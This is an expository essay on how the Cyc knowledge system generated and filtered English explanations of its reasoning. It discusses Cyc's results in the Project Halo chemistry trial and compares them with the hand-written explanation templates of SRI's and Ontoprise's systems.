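Cyc could already put any detail into English, however minor, so Cycorp's main problem with explanations in Halo was getting Cyc to leave details out. Much of the team's work on explanations went into strengthening the filters that did this, but the filters still let too much through at the end of the trial. Long calculations caused a lot of the trouble, because when an answer used an equation, Cyc could write out every step of the arithmetic and obscure the principle of chemistry behind the answer. Cycorp later reported substantial progress on filtering in other projects, but gave no figures.

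The simplest filter is a rule that removes every support of a certain type. The table applies five such rules to the sodium hydroxide derivation. These rules are examples, not Cycorp's own list. The stars again mark the statements of chemistry.

| Support | Filter that would remove it |
|---|---|
| 1. The sample is a sodium hydroxide solution. | Facts stated in the question |
| 2. Sodium hydroxide is a strong base. ★ | Class membership |
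| 3. Strong bases are strong electrolytes. ★ | Class membership |
| 4. A solution takes its solute's electrolyte status. | Things the reader already knows |
| 5. Strong electrolytes dissociate completely. ★ | None |
| 6. The sample holds 0.5 mol in 500 mL. | Facts stated in the question |
| 7. 500 mL is 0.5 L. | Unit conversion |
| 8. 0.5 divided by 0.5 is 1.0. | Arithmetic |

If we apply every filter except the one for class membership, three supports remain:

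- Sodium hydroxide is a strong base.
- Strong bases are strong electrolytes.
- Strong electrolytes dissociate completely.

This is a good result, since these are exactly the starred lines. If we add the class-membership filter, only the line about dissociation remains, and the reader is no longer told that sodium hydroxide is a strong electrolyte.

The class-membership filter gives a poor result here, but filtering is reasonable because most facts of this type are too obvious to print. A derivation about Lincoln, for example, might need the facts that he was a man, that men are people and that people are animals. But "strong bases are strong electrolytes" has the same form in CycL as "dogs are mammals", so a filter that checks only the form has to keep both or drop both.

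A filter could instead select facts by microtheory, keeping class-membership facts from chemistry and dropping those from everyday life. That would work for sodium hydroxide but not for the eighteen-year-old loan applicant with twenty years in one job, because the whole explanation of that error is the everyday fact that people don't start work before they are born.

Even in the good result, the reader can't see where the answer, 1.0, came from, because none of the three remaining lines contains a number. Restoring the amounts, the conversion and the division would fix this but add three sentences. A chemist would just write "0.5 mol / 0.5 L = 1.0 M". A filter can't produce that line by deleting steps, because the line combines three supports into one. Cyc would need a separate rule for summarising a calculation.

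### Who the filter is for

A student might know that sodium hydroxide dissociates completely but still answer 0.001 molar, because she forgot to convert millilitres to litres and divided 0.5 by 500. The three-line explanation contains only things she already knew. The filter removed the line she needs, "500 mL is 0.5 L", as trivial.

She at least knows that her answer differs from Cyc's and may find the mistake herself. It is worse when the missing step is false. Hydrogen chloride is a strong acid, and in water it dissociates completely. In toluene, an oily solvent, it hardly dissociates at all. The rule that a solution takes its solute's electrolyte status, as worded in the table, ignores the solvent. Cyc could therefore use it to conclude that hydrogen chloride dissociates completely in toluene. The filtered explanation would be:

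> Hydrogen chloride is a strong acid. Strong acids are strong electrolytes. Strong electrolytes dissociate completely.

A chemist might well accept every line, because chemists say such things about solutions in water without mentioning the water. The mistake is in the rule about solutions, which the filter removed because it looked like common knowledge.

On a mailing list about the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data in a form that programs can reason with, Halpin (2005) agreed that most people would rely on the English explanation more than anything else when checking a statement. But he warned that an explanation that missed "surprising inferences" could give them an unwarranted sense of security.

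Printing every step isn't safe either. A chemist who would probably notice the rule about solutions on the fourth line of eight would probably miss it on line 312 of 500.

Someone checking an answer seems to need almost the opposite filter from a learner. The checker can do without arithmetic and categories that hold by definition, but needs to see the rules that have exceptions and the facts supplied about the particular case. In the sodium hydroxide derivation, these are the two facts from the question and the rules about solutions and dissociation. Of the three lines that made such a good explanation earlier, this filter keeps only the one about dissociation.

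Cyc marks each assertion as a default or as always true and records who entered it, which gives a filter for checkers some of the information it would use. The learner's filter is harder to build because it depends on what is worth telling someone. Witbrock and colleagues ran into this problem when people reviewed facts that Cyc had suggested for its own knowledge base. They found that reviewers needed to rate a sentence's interest separately from its truth. Their example is "George W. Bush is sitting down", which may be true but isn't worth storing.

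Cycorp did give Cyc some ways to estimate relevance. Panton and colleagues describe Fact Sheets, which are collections of facts about a person, a conference or anything else a user is researching. A fact counts as relevant if the user asks for it, if it is a type of fact that people commonly know about such things, or if Cyc has some other reason to consider that type appropriate. For example, an engineer may have listed the type, or it may lead to interesting inferences. Apart from the user's request, these criteria would give the student and the chemist the same facts.

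### An interactive explanation

A system can avoid some of this guesswork by letting readers ask for what they want. *Interactive Natural Language Explanations of Cyc Inferences* (Baxter, Shepard and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of Cyc that does this.

The user starts by composing a question from English templates. An invented example for the sodium hydroxide problem is "What is the concentration of ___ in ___ of ___?" Using templates takes less skill than the ordinary way to question Cyc, which is to write CycL sentences in Cycorp's *query tool*. Templates are also safer than free English, which Cyc could misread and then explain the answer to the wrong question.

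When Cyc finds an answer, it presents the answer and its chain of reasoning in English. To choose how to present the chain, Cyc reasons about its own proof, which it can examine like any other data. CycL suits this task because it allows statements about other statements, such as Panton and colleagues' example, "This rule was entered by Doug Lenat on March 2, 1986".

In principle, a filter can be one more rule in the knowledge base. An engineer could write "omit unit conversions" as a default and add an exception for readers who are learning about units. The filter could also use facts about people that are already in Cyc, such as that chemists know what a mole is. This is much more flexible than a fixed list of step types to delete. The best way to present a proof depends on the reader, though Baxter and colleagues describe the goal as finding the "optimal" presentation. Cyc could apply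 the exception for learners only if someone had entered the fact that this reader was learning about units.

The interface also lets users trace a fact to an outside source, such as a textbook, where possible. Fact Sheets record the source document and also who interpreted it. This is useful because a misreading of a reliable textbook has the same citation as a correct reading.

Sources are easiest to provide for specific facts. There is probably nothing to cite for a common-sense rule such as "people who die stay dead", though few readers will dispute it. The rule about solutions is also the kind that textbooks leave unstated, but it fails for solutions in toluene.

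### Opening one step at a time

Drill-down applies the same idea to the derivation by showing a short justification first and further steps on request. artint.info's *Knowledge Representation Issues* describes a general way to do this, much like MYCIN's HOW command. The user asks "how" about an answer, the system displays the rule it used, and the user can then ask "how" about any of the rule's conditions.

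For the sodium hydroxide question, the first request would bring up three lines:

- The sample is a strong electrolyte.
- Strong electrolytes dissociate completely.
- The sample's sodium hydroxide concentration is 1.0 molar.

A student who forgot to convert the volume could open the line about the sodium hydroxide concentration and find "500 mL is 0.5 L", while one who didn't see why the sample is a strong electrolyte could open the line about that, so the system didn't have to predict which step a student needed explained.

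In a larger derivation, the reader can skip many more lines. If every conclusion has three supports and the tree is six levels deep, there are 1,092 lines below the answer, but a reader who opens one line at each level sees only 18 of them. This helps only if she chooses the right line every time. A reader who does not know where the problem lies may end up opening every line.

That is a serious limitation for anyone checking an answer. Drill-down lets readers recover a filtered step they know they want, but it helps much less when they don't know that anything is missing. In the toluene example, the faulty rule would be under the line "the sample is a strong electrolyte". A chemist who already suspects the solvent will open that line and find the rule at once, but one who hasn't thought about the solvent has no particular reason to open it.

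A reader can also get stuck at a line that has no further steps beneath it. If she doesn't know what "dissociate" means, opening the line about strong electrolytes will at best take her to the textbook that Cyc cites. She needs a different explanation of the same step, but drill-down only provides more steps.

Other researchers had worked on this problem well before 2005. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, argued that explaining is a dialogue, and that the expert systems of the time couldn't take part in one. Their own system planned each explanation and recorded its goals, the plans it used and the assumptions it made. It could use this record to clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood, or to work out what an ambiguous follow-up question referred to. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system that let users interrupt an explanation,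 dealt with the interruption and then resumed.

Both systems had to keep track of the conversation. Cyc's derivation contains what Cyc concluded, but not what it has told the user or whether she understood it. Panton and colleagues thought a true assistant would have to remember the user's questions and its own replies, so that it could handle a request such as "Just show me the ones from 2001 or later".

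### Confirming or rejecting conjectures

A filter has to check how Cyc obtained a support as well as its content. The explanation needn't print that the sample is a sodium hydroxide solution when the question states it. But in the example of the unlabelled cleaning product, this is a conjecture and the whole answer depends on it, so no filter should remove it.

In Baxter and colleagues' interface, users can confirm or deny such conjectures from within the explanation. If the user checks the bottle and finds sodium hydroxide, she can confirm the conjecture, and the answer no longer depends on a guess. If the label says ammonia, she can deny it, and the argument for 1.0 molar fails. This is probably the most useful interaction in the design, because it takes the user straight to the weakest step.

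She does have to know whether the conjecture is true, and finding out can be slow. The best evidence comes from a separate tool that Witbrock and colleagues used to review facts suggested by Cyc, many of them conjectures of the same sort. For example, Cyc might suggest that an AI researcher who lives in Austin works for Cycorp. Reviewers got through about four sentences a minute, but only one a minute when they had to find out whether each was true, on unfamiliar material about terrorist organisations. At that rate, an answer that rests on ten conjectures could take ten minutes to check.

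Users might confirm whatever sounds right to save time. Cyc makes a conjecture because it would fit with what is already known, so even the false ones tend to sound reasonable. Witbrock and colleagues found that many of Cyc's suggestions were reasonable but false. Offering only "confirm" and "deny" would push unsure users to guess, so the interface should also let them leave a conjecture undecided.

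*WhyNot* describes Chalupsky's tool for failed queries, which handles missing knowledge differently. When a query returns "unknown", the tool looks for a small set of plausible partial proofs. These suggest which fact might be missing, or which inference the system should have made but didn't. The tool belongs to another reasoning system, PowerLoom, but its first users applied it to a version of Cyc's knowledge base with over a million facts and 35,000 rules. Because a partial proof gives the user no answer to rely on, she is less likely to overlook the missing knowledge than with abduction, which gives her a provisional answer that includes a guess.

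### Whether the changes helped

No published study seems to have measured what readers gained from the later filters or the interactive display. Cycorp's list of publications includes the paper by Baxter and colleagues, but no title on the list mentions such a test. The reviewing rates measure how fast people can judge single sentences, not whether an explanation helped them. The Halo grades don't measure the benefit of these features either, because the chemists marked printed answers before Cycorp made its later improvements.

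Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving chemists the same derivations in full, filtered, and with drill-down, planting a false rule in some of them, and recording how long each chemist took and whether she found it. They would need to count the wrong answers the chemists approved as well as ask which version they preferred. The filtered explanation of hydrogen chloride in toluene would probably do well on speed and preference, even though it omits the only wrong step.

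## The Halo chemistry trial and its grades

In Project Halo, three chemists marked Cyc's explanations lower than those of two rival systems. Vulcan Inc., a company run by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid for the trial. Vulcan eventually wanted to build Digital Aristotle, a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, tutor students and help researchers. Before building it, Vulcan wanted to find out how well existing reasoning systems could answer new questions and explain the answers in English. It deliberately made the test hard enough to expose their weaknesses.

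### Seventy pages in four months

Vulcan hired three teams. Cycorp entered a system built on Cyc. Ontoprise, a German software company, entered one called OntoNova. SRI International, a research institute in California, entered the third with the University of Texas at Austin and the aircraft maker Boeing.

Each team had four months to put 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook into its own formal language. The pages covered the amounts of substances in a reaction, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. By one count, they contained nearly 100 laws of chemistry. Vulcan decided against physics because many physics questions rely on diagrams, and interpreting those is a hard problem of its own.

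Vulcan kept the deadline short so that the teams would have to use the technology they already had, which for Cycorp included its English generator. Cycorp's entry, OpenHalo, started with the 6,000 concepts in OpenCyc and added 1,000 new concepts and 8,000 from the full version of Cyc. Many of those 8,000 were there to generate English, so the chemists read Cyc's ordinary, general-purpose English.

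SRI's team also had four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary for the engineers. Cycorp and Ontoprise used only engineers, who had to learn the chemistry as they worked.

### The exam

After four months, Vulcan locked the three systems away on identical servers and only then released the exam, so no team could adapt its system to the questions. According to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the Texas team's page about the results, the author of the exam was a chemistry professor who knew Advanced Placement (AP) tests well. American high-school students take AP tests to earn college credit. The exam had 100 questions with 168 separately marked parts:

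| Section | Questions | Marked parts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | 50 | Choose the products when the sodium azide in an air bag decomposes. |
| Detailed answer | 25 | 80 | Balance five reactions and say what type each one is. |
| Free-form | 25 | 38 | Explain why tap water conducts electricity well but pure water doesn't. |

Vulcan meant the free-form questions to go somewhat beyond the 70 pages. Some of them called for common sense, which should have suited Cyc.

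The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages by hand, so none of the systems had to read English. A committee checked the translations by imagining a student fluent in both languages. If she could infer more from the formal version than from the English one, the team had given its system unfair help. Angele, Moench and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, report a doubtful case from their own Ontoprise team. The exam said that methane "reacts with oxygen", but their engineer entered that methane burns, which a student would have had to work out.

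Vulcan's staff then ran the systems and printed the results. Every answer needed an explanation, even on multiple-choice questions. Three chemistry professors, working separately, gave each part two equally weighted scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for correctness and one for the explanation.

### The scores

The SRI team's own paper, by Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, gives the average scores for all three systems. Each is a percentage of the 168 marks available:

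| System | Correctness score | Justification score |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues equate SRI's score of 49% with a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which is enough for course credit at some good universities. The average student gets 2.82. The comparison favors the machine, since a real AP test covers the whole syllabus and the Halo test covered only 70 pages of it.

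The systems' strengths varied by section. Exact figures are easiest to give for SRI:

| Section | SRI correctness | SRI justification | Cyc's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 51% | Slightly above 50% |
| Detailed answer | 42% | 34% | Slightly ahead of both rivals |
| Free-form | 35% | 22% | Well behind SRI |

Cyc's free-form result surprised Vulcan and the teams, because OpenHalo's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's. Cycorp couldn't show that the extra knowledge had helped anywhere in the exam.

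### How much of the gap came from the explanations

Cyc had the lowest justification score, but that alone doesn't mean its explanations were much worse. A system that found no answer printed no explanation, and Barker and colleagues say graders rarely gave marks to a good explanation of a wrong answer. Cyc had fewer right answers than its rivals, so it had fewer chances to earn justification marks.

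Dividing the justification score by the correctness score roughly corrects for this. The result is the share of a mark that an average right answer earned for its explanation:

- Cycorp: 24 / 37 = 0.65
- Ontoprise: 32 / 44 = 0.73
- SRI: 36 / 49 = 0.73, or 0.75 from the unrounded marks (61 / 81.5)

If Cyc's right answers had earned justification marks at SRI's rate, its justification score would have been 37 × 0.73 = 27% (28% with the unrounded ratio) instead of 24%. SRI scored 36%, so only 3 to 4 of the 12 points between the two systems reflect worse explanations of right answers. The other 8 or 9 points reflect Cyc having fewer right answers to explain.

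This calculation assumes that wrong answers earned almost no justification marks. If they earned a few, Cyc's explanations look worse. Cyc had about 106 marks' worth of wrong answers and SRI about 87, so if wrong answers earned a twentieth of a mark each on average, Cyc would have gained more marks from them than SRI. Cyc's right answers would then have earned only 0.56 of a mark each for their explanations, against 0.70 for SRI's, and worse explanations would account for about 5 of the 12 points.

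The mix of questions matters too. SRI's ratio was higher on detailed answers (0.82) than on multiple choice (0.73), and Cyc earned a larger share of its marks on detailed answers than SRI did. With Cyc's mix, SRI's ratio would probably have been a little above 0.75. Together, the two corrections might raise the share of the gap due to explanations to about half.

The comparison with Ontoprise also slightly favors Cyc, which produced an explanation for every question it got right. Angele and colleagues report that OntoNova lost justification marks on a question it had answered correctly because a typing error stopped the explanation rule from working. For another question, nobody had written the rule. OntoNova's 0.73 therefore includes some right answers without a proper explanation, and the explanations it did print must have scored higher than that.

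### Why Cyc had fewer right answers

Cyc scored nearly 20 points below SRI on the multiple-choice section. This gap of almost 10 marks made up about half of the difference in correctness between the two systems over the whole exam.

Part of the reason was how Cyc chose a letter. It first tried to prove that one of the five options was right. If that failed, it tried to prove options wrong. Sometimes more than one option survived and Cyc printed several letters, which the graders gave no credit. The other teams had decided in advance, for each question, whether their system should prove the right option or eliminate the wrong ones. The exam had no penalty for a wrong guess, so a student who had narrowed five options to two would have guessed.

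Cyc also had trouble finishing. SRI's system took about 5 hours and OntoNova about 2, but Cyc ran for more than 12. A memory leak crashed its server, and Vulcan's staff restarted it and let it run until time was up. Cycorp later ran an improved version, which needed about 27 hours. Some questions may have gone unanswered in the official run because Cyc was slow.

Vulcan and the teams tried to find out why each system lost marks. In *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) describe the list of failure types they drew up to compare three very different systems. The teams then tried to assign every lost mark to a type. Friedland and colleagues found the exercise useful but concluded that the list needed finer and more precise categories.

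The most common problem was incorrect chemistry in the knowledge bases. In *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides from Vulcan, Greaves attributes most failures to the contractors' lack of chemistry knowledge. Even SRI's engineers, who had chemists to consult, entered a rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would know is false. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation concerned a solution, but the exam had a question about a chemical heated to 300°C. The rule about solutions that failed for hydrogen chloride in toluene relied on a similar unstated assumption.

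Other knowledge was correct but worked in only one direction. OntoNova could calculate the pH of an acid from its acid constant, but it couldn't calculate the constant from the pH, as a question about vitamin C required. All three systems also failed questions about their own methods.

These examples come from Cyc's rivals, but Cycorp, like Ontoprise, had relied on engineers, and both companies said afterwards that they would use chemists if they did it again. Better English could not have recovered the marks lost because the chemistry was missing or wrong.

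### What the chemists disliked

Graders mostly commented that the point of Cyc's explanations was hard to find. One wrote that the calculations were "correct but once again buried", and a common remark was "not well focused". Graders also complained that the explanations repeated arguments and that proofs took too long to make progress. For some multiple-choice questions, the explanation showed why the other options were wrong but never proved the right one.

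One grader thought half a page was enough for any question on the exam. At about 14 words per support and 500 words per page, half a page holds about 17 supports, while Cyc's 16-page explanations would have held more than 500 supports each. To satisfy that grader, Cyc's filters would have had to remove about 97% of the supports and still keep the right ones.

The other systems had milder versions of the same problem. Barker and colleagues say the most common fault in SRI's explanations was the wrong level of detail, usually too much. When a passage appeared several times with small changes, the graders wanted one general statement that covered every case. Occasionally an explanation was too short. For example, the system might look up an equilibrium constant when the grader wanted to see it derived.

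### Cycorp's objection

Cycorp objected that its low justification scores were not due to mistakes. It said graders rarely found anything incorrect in Cyc's explanations and seemed to value brevity more than correctness or completeness. Cycorp staff also put their names to a harsher joint assessment by Vulcan and the three teams, which called Cyc's explanations extremely verbose and "often unintelligible to domain experts".

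The complaint about brevity is weak, because Vulcan had asked for clear and concise explanations from the start, and UT-Austin lists "succinct" among the requirements for full marks. Even a complete explanation did not meet these requirements if the relevant law of chemistry was hard to find among pages of arithmetic.

Cycorp's claim that its explanations were correct is better supported, since they came directly from the derivations. The graders found no mistakes, but that isn't strong evidence that there were none, because a grader who could see that the final answer was right had little reason to check every step.

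If the graders marked consistently, though, most of Cyc's right answers came with an explanation that a chemist thought was worth at least half a mark, so "often unintelligible" can't describe most of them. The explanations for right answers earned 0.65 of a mark on average. Even if all the others received full marks, only about 35% could have received nothing, or about 44% if wrong answers earned a few of the marks.

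Both sides may have been describing real explanations of different lengths. All three graders liked some justifications, and Cyc's better ones were far easier to follow than those that ran for many pages.

### How far to trust the grades

The graders had not agreed on a standard, and it shows. Barker and colleagues give the marks that each of them awarded to SRI's system, out of 168:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
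|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 86.5 | 81 | 77 |
| Justification | 57 | 58 | 68 |
| Justification / correctness | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Grader 1 graded the answers most generously and the explanations most strictly, while Grader 3 did the reverse on the same pages. The ratios for this system differ by 0.22, about twice the difference between SRI's and Cycorp's average ratios. The graders agreed even less about the other two systems' explanations.

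The figure of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence by itself of how good Cyc's explanations were. The ranking is more reliable, because every grader marked all three systems. UT-Austin reports that the graders all put the systems in the same order, and that the results were statistically significant with at least 95% confidence. UT-Austin doesn't name the test and belonged to the winning team, but Ontoprise also accepted that it had come second on both scores. With only three graders, though, the gap between Cyc and the others could easily have been larger or smaller.

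Some of the disagreement was probably unavoidable. AP graders have guidelines for marking students' work, but students don't hand in proofs that repeat a paragraph word for word or fill 16 pages. There was no rule for how many marks to deduct for this, so the graders had to decide for themselves. Vulcan considered training future graders to make their marks more consistent.

The graders also expected answers to follow exam conventions. In a calculation, they wanted the equation first, then the numbers substituted into it, then the result. They objected to answers with too many significant figures, although one grader pointed out that students do this too. These conventions are reasonable in a chemistry exam, but an explanation can break them and still be clear. A doctor who wanted to know why Cyc had picked a patient for a study would have quite different expectations.

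Printing the results put Cyc at a particular disadvantage. UT-Austin says that verbose and redundant explanations lost marks partly because the trial didn't allow drill-down, which lets readers open up more detail when they want it. Cyc could have gained more from drill-down than its rivals because it had the most detail to hide, but it would still have had to choose the right lines to show first.

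An explanation could also change with how an engineer encoded the question. Angele and colleagues encoded a question about the pH of 1.0 molar hydrochloric acid in two ways. The first described the acid as a mixture and asked for the mixture's pH, and the second called the pH calculation directly. OntoNova gave the correct answer, 0, both times but explained it differently, and only the second explanation cited the textbook's table of strong acids. Ontoprise was the only team to study this, and it tried just two questions, so nobody knows how much the encodings affected Cyc's marks.

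*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes further limits of the pilot, which covered a small part of one subject and relied on specialists in formal logic both to build the knowledge bases and to translate the questions. The pilot therefore did not show how the systems would perform in other fields or with ordinary users.

The choice of subject may have affected Cyc's grades a good deal. Chemistry problems are full of arithmetic, which Cyc explained worst. Its derivation about Lincoln's presidency needs no equations, and its explanations might have earned better marks on questions of that kind.

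## Generated text compared with hand-written explanations

SRI and Ontoprise, the two teams that beat Cycorp in the trial, had engineers write the English for their explanations by hand. Like Cyc, their systems built each explanation from a record of the reasoning. But their engineers decided beforehand which steps to include and how to word them, whereas Cyc's generator and filters determined both.

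### SRI's explanation templates

SRI's system used a language called KM (the Knowledge Machine), whose reasoning engine records the rules behind every fact it derives. Barker and colleagues decided not to print this record unedited. They had learned from experience with expert systems that users can't follow such a record, and much of it described routine steps such as handling variables and converting units.

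Instead, engineers picked out the facts that a reader would want explained and attached an explanation template to each. A template has three parts:

- The entry text, which the system prints first.
- The dependent facts, which it explains next.
- The exit text, which it prints last and which gives the result.

Each template is a text with gaps that the system fills with the names and numbers of the case. A dependent fact can have its own template, so one explanation can contain another.

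The published example is a law about the concentration of ions in a solution. If the dissolved substance is a strong electrolyte, the law sets the concentration to its maximum. The template for this part of the law lists one dependent fact, the substance's electrolyte status. The table shows what the system printed for sodium hydroxide (NaOH), beside the closest of the eight Cyc-style sentences constructed earlier.

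| Part of the explanation | SRI's output | Cyc-style sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry text, ion concentration | If a solute is a strong electrolyte, the concentration of ions is maximal | If SOLUTION is an instance of strong electrolyte and SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION, then the degree of dissociation of SUBSTANCE in SOLUTION is 100 percent. |
| Entry text, electrolyte status | Checking the electrolyte status of NaOH. | None |
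| Reason for the status | Strong acids and bases are strong electrolytes. | Strong base is a type of strong electrolyte. |
| The reason applied to this case | NaOH is a strong base and is therefore a strong electrolyte. | Sodium hydroxide is a type of strong base. |
| Exit text, electrolyte status | NaOH is thus a strong electrolyte. | None |
| Exit text, ion concentration | The concentration of ions in NaOH is 1.00 molar. | 0.5 divided by 0.5 is equal to 1.0. |

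SRI's output has 52 words, while the eight Cyc-style sentences have 115. Four of those eight, about the solute, the rule for solutions, the amounts and the unit conversion, have no counterpart in SRI's output, which is also much easier to follow. The engineer could write "therefore" and "thus" because she knew what would come before each sentence.

Even so, a chemist could find several faults in it. Two consecutive lines conclude that NaOH is a strong electrolyte, probably because they come from different pieces of hand-written text. The figure of 1.00 appears without any calculation because the electrolyte status was the only dependent fact. "The concentration of ions" is ambiguous, since the solution is 1.00 molar in sodium ions and 1.00 molar in hydroxide ions, or 2.00 molar in total. An engineer could fix the template by adding the amount of NaOH to the dependent facts and naming the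 ion in the exit text, which would improve every later explanation that used the law.

SRI's engineers also used a template to organise the answer to a whole exam question. One question was what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The right answer is that nickel hydroxide precipitates, or comes out of the solution as a solid. The template for this question had three dependent facts: the type of reaction, its products, and the type of substance each product is. The system therefore explained that the two compounds swap ions, named the products, and cited a table in the textbook to show that nickel hydroxide is insoluble. It printed nothing about the solubility of the other product, sodium nitrate, because the template for precipitates applied only to substances the system had classified as precipitates.

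This explanation is well chosen, but an engineer chose its outline, presumably after reading the question, since the template is part of the question's translation into KM. Cycorp, by contrast, had to finish its filters before it saw the exam. Some of the advantage of SRI's explanations may therefore come from engineers' decisions about individual questions, which a system answering questions from the public couldn't rely on.

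### Ontoprise's second round of inference

Ontoprise's system, OntoNova, first solved the problem and logged the rules it had successfully applied, along with the value of each variable. A second, identical inference engine then applied a separate set of explanation rules to this log.

Angele and colleagues show how this worked for a question about an acid's dissociation constant, Ka, which measures how readily the acid splits into ions. The solution in the question has a concentration of 0.2 molar and a pH of 3.0.

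1. OntoNova applies a rule named `phvaluephH`, which converts the pH into a hydrogen ion concentration of 0.0010 molar.
2. It applies another rule, `kavalueMPhKa`, which calculates Ka from that concentration and the 0.2.
3. It logs both rules with their values, including a Ka of 4.99 × 10⁻⁶.
4. In the second round, an explanation rule finds the entry for `kavalueMPhKa`, rounds Ka to two figures and inserts the values into a hand-written text.
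5. Another explanation rule does the same for `phvaluephH`, and OntoNova prints its text underneath as a supporting step.

The main text follows the order the chemists wanted. It first gives the equation Ka = [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA], where the brackets stand for the concentrations of hydrogen ions, negative ions and the acid. It then explains that [H⁺] and [A⁻] are equal for this kind of acid, and gives the calculation as 0.0010 × 0.0010 / 0.2 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶.

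Ontoprise filtered its explanations mainly by choosing which rules to name. Engineers named the rules that mattered for justifying an answer, many of them laws from the textbook, and left out rules that only translated between two ways of storing the same information. OntoNova had 345 rules for answering questions and 138 for explaining the answers. If each explanation rule covered one answering rule, about 60% of the answering rules had no explanatory text.

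Besides filling in gaps, the second round could in principle shorten explanations and adapt them to the reader. For example, a precipitation reaction takes three steps in OntoNova: the substances split into ions, some of the ions combine into an insoluble compound, and the compound leaves the solution. Angele and colleagues suggest an explanation rule that would summarise all three. Another rule could detect that OntoNova had ranked two acids by two different methods, and explain only one of the methods. Others could adjust the level of detail for a novice or an expert.

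Ontoprise ran short of time and mostly used the second round to fill in templates. Vulcan and the three teams still considered the approach "very promising in the near term". The approach doesn't depend on hand-written English. Cyc could use similar rules to merge the steps of a derivation that belong together, then generate sentences from the result.

### Labour and reuse

Barker and colleagues estimate the work that went into SRI's knowledge base:

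| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Designing the basic representations | 4 |
| Summarising the chemistry | 6 |
| Encoding it in KM | 15 |
| Writing the explanations | 3 |
| Total | 28 |

The person who wrote the explanations, whom SRI called the "explanation engineer", had to cover about 150 laws and 65 terms, an average of three or four a day. But a single law could take up to 40 rules in KM.

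Explanations therefore made up only about 11% of SRI's work. Most of its effort went into encoding the chemistry, which every team had to do. Each team spent roughly $10,000 per page of the textbook, so SRI's explanations cost about $1,100 per page, assuming a month of work on them cost the same as any other month. An automatic generator could have saved SRI at most that much, and Cycorp saved less because it had to work on its filters.

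Ontoprise wrote 138 explanation rules by hand and still apparently needed the least labour of the three teams, which also suggests that writing explanations by hand wasn't a great burden. Angele and colleagues say that Ontoprise used two person-years, against four for each of its rivals. SRI's own breakdown comes to only 2.3 person-years, but the figure of four may include other work, such as translating the exam. There is no similar breakdown for Cycorp.

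The case for Cyc's method is stronger for a larger project. At SRI's rate, explanations for a 1,000-page textbook would take about 43 person-months, and a physics textbook would need mostly new templates. Cyc's sentence patterns are attached to relations rather than rules, so a pattern for volume or for "is a type of" would work in both physics and chemistry.

Halo couldn't test this because it covered only one subject. It did give Cycorp a chance to show that existing knowledge helps with a new subject, but Cyc's far larger knowledge base brought no measurable advantage. SRI had a much smaller library of general concepts, but estimated that 10 to 20% of its final chemistry knowledge base came from reused material. Cycorp also had not yet shown that it could merge its new chemistry knowledge back into the main Cyc system.

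Cyc's English generator might still save more work than it requires if it were used for ten subjects. But part of the extra knowledge in Cycorp's entry was there to support the generator, so the method itself took a lot of work, most of which Cycorp had done before the trial began.

### When the wording no longer matches the rule

Barker and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in hand-written explanations. The engineer has to write many rules twice, once in KM and once in English, and nothing in KM checks that the two versions agree. The facts a template cites can also differ from those the system used.

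A hand-written explanation can include steps the system didn't take, which can be useful. Suppose the system answers a question by looking up a stored equilibrium constant, and a student wants to know where the constant comes from. An engineer could write a template that shows how to derive it from measured concentrations. The student would learn more chemistry, but the explanation would be less faithful to how the system got its answer. If someone had mistyped the stored constant, the student could read a correct derivation beside a wrong answer.

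In the trial, OntoNova's explanations may also have concealed errors. Angele and colleagues report that its explanations for one multiple-choice question "fit pretty well" even though parts of the knowledge base had slight bugs. They don't describe the bugs, so it's unclear how much the explanations concealed.

The Ka question shows how an explanation could become wrong after an edit. OntoNova divided by 0.2, the total concentration of the acid. Strictly, [HA] is the concentration of acid that hasn't split into ions, which is 0.2 − 0.0010 = 0.199. The difference hardly matters for such a weak acid, but it does for stronger ones. Suppose an engineer corrects the rule by adding the subtraction but forgets to change the explanation. The table applies the rule to the original question and to a 0.1 molar solution of a stronger acid with a pH of 2.0.

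| | Original question | Stronger acid |
|---|---|---|
| Ka from the old rule | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 |
| Ka from the corrected rule | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 |
| Calculation printed after the edit | 0.0010 × 0.0010 / 0.2 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 × 0.010 / 0.1 = 0.0011 |

The explanation for the original question looks the same as before, and its arithmetic is still right to two figures. For the stronger acid, the new answer is better, but the printed calculation is wrong, since it should come to 0.0010. OntoNova divided correctly by 0.09, but that number doesn't appear in the explanation, so a student who checked the calculation would probably think OntoNova had made a mistake in the division.

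Automatic tests might not catch wording that should have changed but didn't. Ontoprise stored its outputs for about 40 textbook exercises and used them to check the knowledge base after changes, but tests of that sort only detect output that has changed. SRI had chemists read its system's output, which is a better safeguard, though they would need to reread the relevant explanations after every edit. Flagging a template whenever someone edits its rule would take less work.

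Cyc doesn't need this precaution, because it would generate the new explanation from the corrected rule. It might include a sentence such as "The concentration of undissociated acid is equal to the total concentration of the acid minus the concentration of hydrogen ions." Engineers also write Cyc's sentence patterns by hand, but the patterns don't describe particular rules, so editing a rule doesn't make them outdated.

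The filter could still take that sentence out. The subtraction is a small piece of arithmetic, just the sort of step that Cycorp needed to remove from its explanations. Without it, the justification might be:

> Ka is equal to [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA]. The hydrogen ion concentration is 0.010 molar. The total concentration of the acid is 0.1 molar. Ka is equal to 0.0011.

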